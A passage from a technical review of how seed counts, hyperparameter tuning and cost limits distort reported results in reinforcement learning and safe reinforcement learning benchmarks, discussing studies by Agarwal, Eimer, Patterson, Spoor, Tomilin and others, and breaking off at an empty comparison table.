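Papers that test on many tasks usually combine the results into one score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) tested whether this averages out the luck in individual runs. They used Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games that allows an agent only two to three hours of play per game. Most published results on it came from three or five runs. Agarwal and colleagues trained each of five well-known algorithms 100 times on every game, then drew small random sets of those runs to see what other papers might have reported.

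Researchers usually reported the median score across games, after rescaling each game so that 0 is random play and 1 is an average human. This median varied so much that two of the algorithms, DER and OTR, may rank in the opposite order to their published scores. Researchers would have needed about 50 to 100 runs to estimate it accurately. The median was also biased, by an amount and in a direction that depended on the algorithm. For the algorithm SPR, the expected median from five runs differed from the median from 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's average lead over a rival algorithm.

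Agarwal and colleagues also found that some papers reported the highest score an agent reached at any evaluation during training, while others reported its score at the end. CURL, a newer algorithm, had appeared to beat DER partly because its published result came from a protocol that took a maximum. When they evaluated DER in the same way, it scored far above that result. Taking the best of several checkpoints involves no hyperparameters, but it inflates a score for the same reason as taking the best of several configurations.

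Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting a range instead of a single number. Researchers resample the runs within each game and recompute the overall score, repeating both steps thousands of times, then report the interval that contains the middle 95 percent of those scores. As the overall score, Agarwal and colleagues prefer the interquartile mean, which pools the runs from all games, drops the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. It needs fewer runs than the median for the same precision and keeps one extraordinary game from dominating the result. With only three runs, though, the intervals were still too narrow.

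An interval of this kind describes variation among the runs used to compute it. If researchers chose a configuration based on those same runs, the interval will be centred on an inflated score and could be both narrow and wrong. They need new runs of the chosen configuration to compute a correct interval.

### Tuning seeds and test seeds

Eimer and colleagues directly measured the performance of tuned configurations on new seeds. They first varied hyperparameters one at a time for PPO, DQN and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous control. They ran five seeds per setting on tasks ranging from small control problems and grid mazes to simulated running robots. Nearly every hyperparameter mattered, and the worst value performed within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases. Average performance changed fairly smoothly with each hyperparameter, but individual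 seeds behaved erratically, and a poor configuration's best seed could outperform a better configuration's typical seed.

Eimer and colleagues then let three automatic tools choose the hyperparameters. Random search draws configurations at random and trains each one fully. DEHB tries many configurations in short training runs and gives longer runs to the promising ones. PB2 trains a population of agents in parallel, regularly replacing the worst with copies of the best and adjusting their hyperparameters. Each tool had a budget of ten full training runs, and they repeated the whole search five times. They retested the chosen configurations on new seeds, ten according to the results table and five according to the main text.

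The table gives the average score on the tuning seeds followed by the average on the test seeds. Lower is better.

| Task | Tuning seeds | DEHB | PB2 | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (PPO) | 1 | 70.6 → 341.3 | 305.3 → 353.7 | 77.8 → 136.8 |
| | 3 | 76.2 → 381.1 | 301.2 → 411.3 | 88.2 → 98.8 |
| | 5 | 79.3 → 465.1 | 228.5 → 471.8 | 89.2 → 116.8 |
| | 10 | 156.0 → 464.8 | 404.9 → 474.4 | 108.3 → 100.1 |
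| Pendulum (SAC) | 1 | 111.5 → 150.5 | 77.8 → 840.7 | 88.6 → 168.3 |
| | 3 | 125.0 → 144.8 | 133.3 → 171.0 | 150.7 → 159.0 |
| | 5 | 127.3 → 350.2 | 134.0 → 661.3 | 134.8 → 397.8 |
| | 10 | 742.4 → 318.6 | 282.0 → 468.6 | 144.5 → 150.2 |

In Acrobot, a two-link arm has to swing its tip above a line. The score is roughly the number of steps this takes, so lower is better, and episodes in the standard version stop after 500 steps. With a single tuning seed, DEHB's choice had an excellent tuning score of 70.6 but averaged 341.3 on test seeds, nearly five times worse. Random search went from 77.8 to 136.8. If a paper had reported only tuning scores, DEHB would have looked like the better tool, even though it did much worse than random search on test seeds.

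Tuning on more seeds, which should make the choice of configuration more reliable, improved test scores only in some cases. Random search's test score on Acrobot improved from 136.8 with one seed to about 100 with three or ten (lower is better). But DEHB's test score on Acrobot got worse, and on Pendulum all three tools did worse with five tuning seeds than with three. Eimer and colleagues suggest that the search becomes harder when a configuration has to work on many seeds at once. DEHB's tuning score on Pendulum fits this explanation, since it worsened from 111.5 to 742.4. With a budget of ten runs, a search may end before it finds a configuration that works on all ten seeds.

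Chance probably explains some of the Pendulum results. For random search with five tuning seeds, the paper reports a test average of 397.8 with a standard deviation of 485.5 across the five searches. Four good searches near 155 and one failure near 1,370 would produce almost exactly those figures. A single bad search could therefore explain why five seeds appeared to do worse than three.

Lucky seeds cannot explain all of the Acrobot results, however. If each training run either succeeds with a score near 75 or fails with a score of 500, then DEHB's single-seed choice, which scored 341.3 on test seeds, would succeed a little over a third of the time. A search could easily pick such a configuration after one lucky run. DEHB's five-seed choice averaged 465.1 on test seeds, which implies that it would succeed less than a tenth of the time. Such a configuration would succeed on all five tuning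 seeds only a few times in a million, yet DEHB's choices averaged 79.3 on those seeds.

Something else probably differed between tuning and testing. Eimer and colleagues do not investigate this, but the design of the tuning tools suggests possible explanations. DEHB relies partly on short training runs, and a configuration that learns fast may not stay good over a full run. PB2's best agent may have inherited its network from agents that had been lucky earlier, an advantage that disappears when a new agent trains from scratch with the same settings. Random search has neither feature, and its gaps on Acrobot were much smaller. The fivefold gap is therefore good evidence that tuning scores can mislead, but a poor estimate of how much selection among noisy configurations inflates scores on its own.

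The paper's larger experiments used three running robots from the Brax simulator and three games from Procgen, which generates new levels at random. Higher scores are better in both. The tools, now including a newer population method called BGT, had budgets of 16 or 64 runs, with five tuning seeds and ten test seeds. When random search's budget rose from 16 to 64 runs on the four-legged Ant robot, the configuration it found scored higher on the tuning seeds (6,344, up from 2,515) but much lower on the test seeds (669, down from 5,165).

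That case is extreme. Across all tools and tasks in these experiments, test scores were higher than tuning scores in 9 of 18 comparisons with the small budget but only 4 of 21 with the large one. These counts are rough because each figure rests on just three searches, but they fit the expectation that a longer search makes the winning score less trustworthy. Tuning also brought real gains. On the HalfCheetah robot, DEHB's 64-run configuration scored 8,202 in tuning and 8,039 on test seeds, compared with 6,904 for the published default settings.

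### One configuration for every task

Test seeds can expose a lucky result, but the task stays the same. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* addresses both seeds and tasks. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) published it under the title *Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning for Reinforcement Learning*. They ran four algorithms on six small control tasks, 250 times for every configuration, and treated the results as each configuration's true performance. They then simulated 10,000 papers by drawing small samples from these results and tuning each algorithm separately on each task, and counted how often a simulated paper would rank the four algorithms in the wrong order.

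| Runs per configuration | CliffWorld | Acrobot | MountainCar | PuddleWorld | LunarLander | Cartpole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 47% | 22% | 18% | 16% | 7% |
| 10 | 19% | 31% | 9% | 16% | 7% | 0% |
| 30 | 14% | 22% | 7% | 8% | 1% | 0% |
| 100 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Ranking two nearly equal algorithms in the wrong order counts as an error, so not all of these errors would matter in practice. Still, with three runs per configuration, about half the simulated papers would have contained a wrong ranking on Acrobot or CliffWorld.

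The benchmark uses one configuration per algorithm for all tasks instead of tuning separately for each task. Researchers run every configuration a few times on every task and convert each score to the fraction of all recorded runs on that task that it beats. They pick the configuration with the best average across tasks, run it roughly 100 more times per task, and report only those results. Averaging over tasks makes the choice less noisy, and the new runs keep the scores used for selection out of the report.

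In 10,000 simulated uses with three tuning runs and 250 final runs, this procedure always found the correct overall ranking. The comparison with separate tuning is a little uneven, because an overall ranking is easier to get right than six separate ones, and the rankings on individual tasks were less consistent. The procedure took about 1,760 hours of processor time, less than separate tuning with ten runs, which still often gave wrong rankings. With ten or fewer tuning seeds, separate tuning also overstated DQN's performance several times as much as this procedure did.

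Scores fell considerably when Patterson and colleagues used a single configuration for all six tasks, in some cases by almost 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. DeepQ, a variant of DQN, looked dependable when tuned for each task, but with the single configuration it did worse than random actions on CliffWorld and LunarLander. DQN also had trouble, because hardly any step size worked well on both Cartpole and PuddleWorld. Anyone could repeat the per-task results with the same settings, but those results depended on finding new settings for each task.

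A cheaper alternative is to tune on a few tasks and report on all of them, as early Atari researchers did. Patterson and colleagues simulated this by choosing the tuning tasks at random, with varying results:

- With two of the six tasks and three seeds per configuration, only about 40 percent of simulated papers found the correct ranking. DQN's score on LunarLander could fall anywhere from 0.05 to 0.98. Using 100 seeds still left the ranking highly variable.
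- With three tasks and 100 seeds, papers could reliably tell DQN from DeepQ, but not the two simpler algorithms from each other. DQN's score on LunarLander remained almost meaningless.
- With four tasks and 100 seeds, results on individual tasks became reasonably stable, though the two simpler algorithms remained indistinguishable. The extra seeds cost more than leaving out two tasks had saved.

More seeds could not fix the two-task design because the main source of uncertainty was the choice of tuning tasks. The experiments were also an easier test than one using only held-out tasks, since the final average included the tuning tasks. However, the six tasks have little in common, and settings might transfer better among similar tasks. The results are evidence against tuning on a couple of arbitrary tasks, but they are weaker evidence about tuning on a carefully chosen set.

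Patterson and colleagues also used their procedure to settle a disagreement about exploration in DDPG. The original algorithm added random noise that drifts smoothly over time, while later authors switched to simpler independent noise and said the change made no difference. Patterson and colleagues tested 36 configurations, with three tuning runs per task and 30 final runs on each of 28 robot-control tasks. The smooth noise performed better on only 10 tasks, and the two kinds of noise did not differ meaningfully overall.

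### Tuning on part of an agent's lifetime

Researchers normally tune an agent over the same training period they report. Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2024), in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this makes little sense for agents that should keep learning after deployment, for example in a water treatment plant. Nobody can run such an agent for its whole life, pick better hyperparameters and start again. They propose tuning only on the first $k$ percent of a lifetime, then keeping the chosen hyperparameters fixed while a new agent runs for the full lifetime.

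They tried this with DQN on two tasks that each lasted 10 million steps, and tuned its hyperparameters on the first 100,000. In the first task, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling objects, and two parts of its observations swap places every 10,000 steps. In the second, it balances a pole on a cart, and the task never changes. DQN learned quickly and then collapsed on both tasks. Since this also happened on the unchanging task, unfamiliar situations cannot fully explain the collapse.

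Tuning on a small part of an agent's lifetime favours settings that learn fast. In the catching task, tuning on 1 percent of the lifetime selected a learning rate of 0.001, and tuning on all of it selected 0.0001. In the pole task, short tuning led to an agent that took random actions 1 percent of the time instead of 10 percent. Performance improved as Mesbahi and colleagues lengthened the tuning period. SAC had a similar problem when a four-legged robot had to switch from walking to running halfway through its life. With settings tuned early in the walking phase, the robot walked better than with the default settings but learned almost nothing about running.

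Several techniques for keeping a network able to learn reduced the collapse, though which ones worked depended on the task. When researchers chose configurations by their worst seed instead of their average performance, they tended to select lower learning rates and more exploration, which maintained performance better over a long agent lifetime.

Tuning over an agent's whole lifetime is selection leakage in time, because the designers see how the agent performs late in its life before they choose its settings. Whether this inflates a result depends on the claim. If a paper claims that a method does well in 10 million steps of training on a simulator, tuning over all 10 million is fair, except that the chosen settings may have benefited from lucky seeds. The same result is weak evidence that the agent would do well in a long deployment that can't be repeated.

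### How far the results apply to safety

The statistics of small samples apply to cost as much as to return. Suppose two methods have true average costs of 24 and 27, on either side of a limit of 25, and cost varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 9. By the formula above, researchers would need about 140 seeds per method to tell them apart reliably. No experiment in this section shows how much cost varies between seeds, so researchers have to use data from safety tasks to work out how many seeds a safety comparison needs.

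The gaps between tuning and test scores are harder to apply to safe reinforcement learning. When training fails on a new seed, return usually falls, but cost could rise or fall. A robot that never learned to move would earn little reward and hit nothing, while one that learned to drive but not to steer might collide often. DEHB's fivefold gap on Acrobot therefore can't be used to predict whether a tuned safety method would exceed its cost limit on new seeds, or by how much.

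The interquartile mean, which this literature recommends, could hide danger because it discards the highest quarter of results, and for cost those are the most harmful runs. The earlier example of a configuration with rare, high-cost failures has a true average cost of 35, but its interquartile mean would approach 20 as researchers add runs. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the full distribution of scores, which would reveal the failures. Mesbahi and colleagues' rule of choosing by the worst seed could suit cost better than choosing by the average, though they tested it only on reward.

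Finding hyperparameters that work across tasks is probably harder in safe reinforcement learning than this evidence suggests. No single DQN step size suited all six small tasks, and a Lagrangian method also needs a multiplier, whose best value grows with the scale of the reward. Patterson and colleagues tested only algorithms without constraints, so the added difficulty is an inference from how the multiplier works.

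## Parameter sweeps on safe reinforcement learning benchmarks

A parameter sweep trains the same method many times with different values of a setting. Two recent sweeps on safety tasks measured both cost and return. Their results seem to conflict on how much settings matter for safety, largely because one sweep varied a multiplier that stayed fixed during training, while the other varied the settings of methods that adjust their own penalty.

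### Tracing the frontier with fixed multipliers

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In the four navigation tasks, a point robot moves in a circle, visits goals, presses buttons or pushes a box. In the four velocity tasks, the simulated robots Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant run forward under a speed limit. On each task, the team tried 25 fixed Lagrange multipliers from 0.1 to 10, with ten seeds each. They also tested two adaptive multiplier updates and one chosen fixed multiplier at two cost limits per task, for a total of 2,480 training runs of 35 million steps each. The figures below are from their March 2026 revision.

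Each multiplier gives one average return and one average cost, measured over the last 5 percent of training. Plotted with cost on the horizontal axis, the 25 points form an estimate of the Pareto frontier, the set of policies for which return cannot rise without cost rising too. This works because training with a fixed multiplier $\lambda$ maximises $J - \lambda J_C$. All points with the same value of that expression lie on a straight line with slope $\lambda$, and the best policy is where the highest such line still touches the achievable region. At that point, a smooth frontier has the same slope as the line:

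$$\frac{dJ}{dJ_C} = \lambda.$$

Increasing the multiplier therefore moves the resulting policy from the flatter, high-cost part of the frontier to the steep, low-cost part.

The slope shows how restrictive a cost limit is, because it gives the return an agent could gain from raising the limit by one unit. On the goal task, chosen fixed multipliers produced a return of 5.8 at a cost of 8.5 and a return of 23.8 at a cost of 25.5, a gain of about one point per unit of cost, so moving the limit from 10 to 25 matters a great deal. On Hopper, the standard adaptive update had the same return of 1,683 with a limit of 25, where its cost was 25, and with a limit of 400, where its cost was 358. Spoor and colleagues add that a steep slope means only that safety requires giving up a lot of return, not that the task is hard to learn.

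The shape of the frontier varied by task. On the circle task, it was steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above that. On the button task, its slope was roughly constant. On Hopper, it was steep below a cost of 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

The Hopper curve has a second steep part, which the true frontier of the task cannot have. An agent could toss a coin before each episode and follow either a policy with a cost of 25 or one with a cost of 400. Its average return and cost would lie halfway between those of the two policies, and with a biased coin it could reach any other point on the line between them. The true frontier therefore never falls below such a line, and its slope cannot increase with cost. The second steep part probably comes from imperfect training, variation between seeds or the smoothing that Spoor and colleagues applied. In a small experiment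 on the circle task, they replaced PPO with SAC and got a less favourable curve, so an empirical frontier depends on the learning algorithm as well as the task.

They also rescaled the cost term, using a technique from Stooke and colleagues, so that a multiplier of 1 gives reward and cost equal influence on each policy update. This should make multipliers easier to compare across tasks, but the slope equation then holds only approximately. Even with the rescaling, the multiplier that corresponded to a cost of 25 ranged from 0.73 on the box-pushing task to 4.33 on the button task. On Hopper, it was 1.11 for a limit of 25 and 0.07 for a limit of 400. A penalty weight tuned for one task or limit is therefore a poor guide to the weight needed for another.

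### How the cost limit changes the winner

Spoor and colleagues compared two ways to adjust the multiplier during training. One is the plain gradient update, and the other is the PID update from Stooke and colleagues, which also reacts to the current violation and to rising cost:

$$\lambda = \max\bigl(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\bigr).$$

Here $\Delta = J_C - d$ is the current violation, $I$ is the running sum of violations, which cannot fall below zero, and $\partial$ is the increase in cost since the last update, or zero if cost fell. The gains $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set the strength of each term. With $K_P$ and $K_D$ at zero, this is essentially the plain update.

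For example, suppose the limit is 25, the proportional, integral and derivative gains are 0.02, 0.035 and 0.01, and cost has just risen from 40 to 50. If the running sum started at zero, the multiplier is $0.5 + 0.875 + 0.1 = 1.475$, compared with 0.875 under the plain update. If cost then drops to 10, the running sum falls to 10 and the multiplier to $-0.3 + 0.35 + 0 = 0.05$, compared with 0.35 under the plain update. The PID update thus raises the penalty sooner when cost is above the limit and removes it sooner once cost falls below the limit.

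On Hopper, the better update depended on the cost limit. The table gives averages over ten seeds, with standard deviations.

| Cost limit | Update | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Gradient | 1,683 ± 38 | 24.5 ± 6.2 |
| 25 | PID | 1,444 ± 510 | 26.6 ± 15.7 |
| 400 | Gradient | 1,683 ± 141 | 357.8 ± 35.0 |
| 400 | PID | 1,713 ± 160 | 347.5 ± 45.0 |

At a cost limit of 25, the gradient update ranks higher because it is feasible and the PID update is not. At 400, both are feasible, and the PID update ranks higher because its return is about 31 points higher. A repeat with ten new seeds could easily reverse either ranking. At the limit of 25, the PID update's average cost is 1.6 over the limit with a standard error of about 5, and the gradient update's is 0.5 under it with a standard error of about 2. At 400, the standard error of the 31-point difference is about 67 points.

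The other tasks provide better evidence. The next table shows which update ranks higher under Ray and colleagues' rule that any feasible agent outranks any infeasible one. The lower and higher limits are 10 and 25 for navigation, and 25 and 400 for velocity.

| Task | Winner at lower limit | Winner at higher limit |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | Gradient | PID |
| Goal | Gradient | Neither feasible |
| Button | Gradient | PID |
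| Push | Gradient | PID |
| Hopper | Gradient | PID |
| Walker2d | Gradient | Gradient |
| HalfCheetah | PID | PID |
| Ant | PID | Gradient |

The winning method changes with the limit on five of the eight tasks. On the four navigation tasks, the gradient update wins all four at a limit of 10, while the PID update wins three at a limit of 25 and no method is feasible on the fourth. An author could therefore favour either update by choosing which limit to report, and in both cases the numbers would be accurate and the limit reasonable.

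Some of these wins are as uncertain as those on Hopper. On the button task with a limit of 25, for example, the gradient update earned slightly more return but lost because its cost averaged 26.7. The PID update's cost averaged 24.9, with a standard deviation of 8.4 across seeds. The PID update's failure on the goal task is clearer. With a limit of 10, its cost averaged 27.5, with a standard deviation of only 2.1 across seeds, while the gradient update kept its cost at 9.1. The PID update earned a return of 22.3 compared with 6.6 for the gradient update, so comparing return alone would have favored the agent that broke the limit.

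This comparison provides little evidence of how well a PID update can perform. Spoor and colleagues tested only one setting, with $K_P$ and $K_I$ at 0.0001 and $K_D$ at zero, so their version did not respond to how fast cost was rising. It also responded very little to the current violation, since a cost 17 above the limit adds only 0.0017 to the multiplier through $K_P$. Stooke and colleagues used a $K_P$ of 0.1, which is 1,000 times larger, in their own test of the rescaling technique. Better gains might have kept the PID update within the stricter limits, and some of the changes in ranking might then have disappeared.

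Spoor and colleagues recommend two or three limits for each task, chosen from steeper and flatter parts of its frontier. They don't recommend the customary limit of 25 for any of the eight tasks. They suggest 20 and 150 for the circle task, and 5, 200 and 400 for Hopper.

### Retesting the chosen multiplier

For each task and limit, Spoor and colleagues also chose an "optimal" fixed multiplier, the value at which the smoothed cost curve from the sweep crosses the limit. They then trained ten more agents with each multiplier. These results come from new training runs, since the total of 2,480 runs counts these agents separately from the sweep, and most of the chosen multipliers, such as 2.31 and 4.33, lie between the values in the sweep. They do not specify whether the new runs used new seeds.

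In these runs, the chosen multiplier exceeded its cost limit in 7 of 16 cases:

| Task | Cost limit | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Button | 10 | 11.4 |
| Push | 10 | 11.9 |
| Goal | 25 | 25.5 |
| Push | 25 | 28.1 |
| Hopper | 400 | 428.9 |
| Walker2d | 400 | 410.2 |
| Ant | 400 | 506.3 |

This has a different cause from the false passes that come from choosing the luckiest configuration, though the two look similar. Spoor and colleagues aimed for an average cost exactly at the limit, so even with a perfectly estimated multiplier, about half of the new averages would have landed above it by chance. Seven out of 16 is what one would expect without selection bias. Anyone who needs a feasible policy would have to aim below the limit, which is why Spoor and colleagues raise the idea of training with a stricter one.

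The misses in the other direction were larger relative to the limit. In six cases, the average cost was less than half the limit. On Ant at a limit of 25, it was 0.5, and the average return was −2,602 with a standard deviation of about 6,700, while both adaptive updates achieved returns above 3,300. Spoor and colleagues attribute small deviations, and one large deviation on the button task, to smoothing of the curves. A sweep with 250 runs per task often failed to predict the cost of a new set of ten runs. The "optimal" multiplier was the best feasible option of the three in only 2 of the 16 cases, so it isn't an upper bound on what adaptive methods can achieve.

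### Seeds needed for safety comparisons

The number of seeds needed to compare two methods depends on how much cost varies between training runs. With a cost limit of 25, the standard deviation of cost for Spoor and colleagues' adaptive updates ranged from 0.6 for the gradient update on the goal task to 28 for the PID update on HalfCheetah, with a median of about 6.4. At the median, distinguishing a true cost of 24 from a true cost of 27 would take about 72 seeds per method by the usual formula. For the PID update on Hopper, it would take about 430. Ten seeds are enough only when the standard deviation is about 2.4 or less.

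Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) studied seed variation with *CRAX*, a benchmark that runs both the simulation and the learning on a graphics processor. It has eight navigation, movement and reaching tasks, each with three difficulty levels. In a comparison on three tasks, its peak speed was 25 to 180 times that of Safety-Gymnasium. This speed made it practical to train seven safe reinforcement learning methods and ordinary PPO for 500 million steps per run, with 20 seeds on the easiest level of every task.

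Tomilin and colleagues calculated a 95 percent confidence interval for each final score and expressed half its width as a percentage of the mean. Averaged over methods, tasks, return and cost, the half-width was about 90 percent with two seeds, 40 percent with three and 22 percent with five. They conclude that further seeds bring only small gains on most tasks, and they use ten for their main results.

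A margin of 22 percent may be precise enough to show that one method earns twice the return of another. But for a policy with a measured cost of 25, it would give an interval from 19.5 to 30.5, which is too wide to tell whether the policy is feasible. With ten seeds, the margin was about 5 percent on Point Goal and Point Circle, but still around 30 percent on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway, partly because agents occasionally failed to learn anything useful.

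Using few seeds can also make a result look more certain than it is. On Point Push and Reacher Reach, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs gave similar results by chance. These are two of the three tasks that Tomilin and colleagues used for their hyperparameter sweeps, with only three seeds per configuration.

### Sweeping the settings of adaptive methods

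Tomilin and colleagues took their basic settings from Brax, a simulator whose default values had been tuned for movement tasks without safety constraints. They then varied one hyperparameter at a time on Point Goal, Point Push and Reacher Reach. They tested both ordinary hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, and safety-specific ones, such as the multiplier's step size.

Cost hardly changed for three of the methods: PPO-Lagrangian, PPO with a PID update, and FOCOPS. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) introduced FOCOPS, which calculates the best policy update under the cost constraint and then trains the network to approximate it. On Point Goal and Point Push, where the cost limit was 25, all three methods finished with costs between 23.3 and 26.4 in all but two configurations. A few costs on Reacher Reach were further from the limit,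 such as 32.0 for PPO-Lagrangian without a bonus for random exploration.

Return varied much more, mostly with the ordinary hyperparameters. Without the exploration bonus, PPO-Lagrangian's return on Point Push fell from 25.3 to 4.7, and with four times the default bonus it rose to 70.1. PPO's clip setting, which limits how much one round of updates can gain from changing an action's probability, also had a large effect. At 0.3, the gain stops once a favourable action has become 30 percent more likely, and at 0.1 it stops at 10 percent. The table shows return on Point Push, with cost in brackets.

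| Method | Clip 0.3 (default) | Clip 0.2 | Clip 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 (24.6) | 74.7 (25.1) | 81.2 (24.9) |
| PPO with PID update | 31.4 (25.2) | 75.3 (24.9) | 81.4 (25.1) |
| P3O | 34.0 (25.3) | 66.7 (25.4) | 82.1 (25.9) |
| FOCOPS (no clip) | 50.3 (24.2) | 50.3 (24.2) | 50.3 (24.2) |

P3O raises its cost penalty step by step while the agent violates the limit. FOCOPS has by far the highest return at the default clip, but all three PPO-based methods beat it by about 31 points when the clip is 0.1.

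Under a strict cost limit of 25, each column has a different winner, with FOCOPS best at 0.3, the PID update at 0.2 and PPO-Lagrangian at 0.1. The last two wins depend on cost differences of 0.2, which are far too small to measure with three seeds. The rise in return is much better supported, since it appears in all three PPO-based methods and is several times the difference between them.

FOCOPS also improves with tuning. In a longer sweep, changing one of its own hyperparameters raised its return on Point Push from 52.8 to 71.2, with a cost of 24.0. The PPO-based methods with a clip of 0.1 still lead, but by about 10 points instead of 31. Most of the apparent gap, whichever methods it favors, therefore depends on which methods were tuned.

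The main CRAX results use default settings for every method. Across the 24 combinations of task and difficulty, P3O had the highest return of any safe method in eight, FOCOPS in six and PPO-Lagrangian in two. Since Tomilin and colleagues did not choose these settings based on benchmark results, the scores should be free of the upward bias that comes from selecting the best-scoring settings. But using defaults doesn't make the comparison fair, because the PPO-based methods share a clip setting that works badly on Point Push, while FOCOPS doesn't use clipping.

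The smaller effects in these sweeps are less reliable. Tomilin and colleagues report that safety-specific hyperparameters changed return by at most a factor of about 2.5 for methods other than PPOSauté, which adds the remaining safety budget to what the agent observes. Their example is P3O on Reacher Reach, where return rose from 31.4 to 76.5 when they changed the initial penalty. But in their main results, the configuration that scored 31.4 averaged 98.6 over ten seeds after the same number of training steps. Differences between seeds, or in how the researchers measured the final score, therefore had a larger effect than the hyperparameter.

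### Why studies disagree about sensitivity

Spoor and colleagues describe the multiplier as highly sensitive, while Tomilin and colleagues found that cost barely responds to most settings. Both findings follow from how the methods work. The value of a fixed multiplier determines where the policy ends up on the frontier, so changing it changes the cost. If the multiplier is adaptive and a change in learning rate pushes cost above the limit, the multiplier increases until cost comes back down. The cost limit then determines the position on the frontier, and the other settings mainly affect how much return the agent earns at that cost.

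How tuning can distort results therefore depends on the method. For a method with a fixed penalty weight, as in much of the work on side effects, choosing the weight by its results directly changes how much harm the agent does. A well-functioning adaptive method keeps average cost close to the limit in most configurations, so tuning mainly raises return. But when costs are this close to the limit, chance determines which configurations count as safe. In the ordinary sweep on Point Push, PPO-Lagrangian's 11 configurations had costs from 24.6 to 25.1, and four exceeded the limit of 25. Reporting only the configurations that met the limit would exclude those four for no meaningful reason.

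The PID method fails if its gains are too low. In CRAX, lowering the proportional gain $K_P$ from 10 to 1 raised the method's cost on Point Goal from 25.1 to 28.3. Low gains could also explain why Spoor and colleagues' PID update missed its limits on a similar task, where it trained for 35 million steps instead of the 500 million in CRAX.

In the earlier FOCOPS paper, Zhang and colleagues tested the method on six robots with speed limits and called its performance "largely insensitive" to two hyperparameters. The first is the temperature, which controls how cautiously the policy moves away from its previous version, and the second is a cap on the cost multiplier. On average, other temperatures gave 7.4 percent worse performance than the best one, and removing the cap lowered performance by 0.3 percent compared with the best cap, which was 2.

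Their detailed results show the same difference between cost and return as CRAX. They divided every score by that of an ordinary PPO agent and set the cost limit at about half of that agent's cost. Across ten temperatures, average cost stayed at 0.50 or 0.51, while average return ranged from 0.53 to 0.73. On the Walker2d robot, the lowest temperature halved the return, from 0.87 to 0.43. "Insensitive" therefore describes cost fairly but is generous for return, since the 7.4 percent average doesn't show how poorly the worst temperatures performed.

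The cap mattered for FOCOPS in one situation, when a cap of 1 raised its cost from 0.47 to 0.61 on HalfCheetah and from 0.51 to 0.62 on a swimming robot, probably because the multiplier could not go high enough to enforce the limit. A capped multiplier that stays at its maximum acts like a fixed one, so cost becomes sensitive to the setting again. The cap mattered more for PPO-Lagrangian, a competing method, whose average return was 0.66 with a cap of 1 and 0.55 without a cap, at almost the same cost.

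The temperature that worked best on the speed-limit tasks did not work best on Point Push in CRAX's version of FOCOPS. On the speed-limit tasks, a temperature of 1.5 gave a return of 0.73 and 0.5 gave 0.64. CRAX used 1.5 as its default for the corresponding setting, but on Point Push 1.5 gave a return of 52.8 and 0.5 gave 71.2. With three seeds and a different implementation, this is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if the original value suited the tasks on which the developers had tried it.

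Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, came to the opposite conclusion about Lagrangian methods. They found that raising the multiplier's learning rate could make performance much worse, and that the multiplier's swings disturbed training. They showed learning curves for one Lagrangian method on a speed-limit task and for another, which learns a separate multiplier for each state, on a driving task. This is weak evidence for a general claim, because it covers only one task per method and the paper proposes a rival method without an adaptive multiplier.

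Their setting also makes the multiplier harder to control. They wanted policies with almost no unsafe events, and required the expected future cost in every state to stay below 0.1. In their setup, that cost can in principle range from 0 to 100. One update can therefore raise the multiplier by almost 100 times its learning rate but lower it by at most 0.1 times that rate. If early exploration drives the multiplier too high, it may take a very long time to come down, and a higher learning rate makes the initial jump larger. With a limit of 25 unsafe events per episode, each update can lower the multiplier by much more.

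The rival method uses a fixed penalty weight, but Zhang and colleagues found that it behaved almost the same at all sufficiently large weights. Unlike the fixed multipliers in the 2025 sweep, this weight applies only to the part of the expected cost above the limit. The penalty is zero once the agent is within the limit, so a larger weight does not push the agent further below it.

Studies also differ in when they measure cost. CRAX's sweeps report cost at the end of training, but much of the multiplier's effect comes earlier. Stooke and colleagues summed all violations during training in four Safety Gym environments, with four runs per setting. With the plain update, the total depended strongly on the multiplier's step size. Small step sizes let cost swing above the limit for long periods, and large ones suppressed the swings but reduced return. Adding the $K_P$ term lowered the total over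 most of the range. Tomilin and colleagues similarly found that, on the easiest level of CRAX, the PID update violated the limit less during training than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either method violated it. If a robot were learning in the real world, the extra violations would cause additional harm even if both methods ended at the same cost.

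## How published safe reinforcement learning papers chose their settings

Benchmark sweeps show how much tuning can change a safety result. It is harder to tell whether tuning changed the result in a particular paper, because readers have only the paper's own account of how the settings were chosen, often in an appendix. Five papers from 2023 to 2026 show how much these accounts differ. They are not a representative sample, so they cannot show how common any practice is.

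Each paper introduces a method and compares it with existing ones. *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Günster, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces D-ATACOM, which uses a known model of a robot's movements to turn each action the agent proposes into a safer one. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) divides every policy update between lowering cost and raising return. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) trains an agent that learns a model of its surroundings and plans with it. *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) introduces PCRPO, which optimizes return, cost or both depending on how close cost is to the limit. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the Lagrange multiplier with ADRC, a control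 technique that estimates disturbances and cancels them.

| Method | Settings chosen for it | Seeds | Baselines | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
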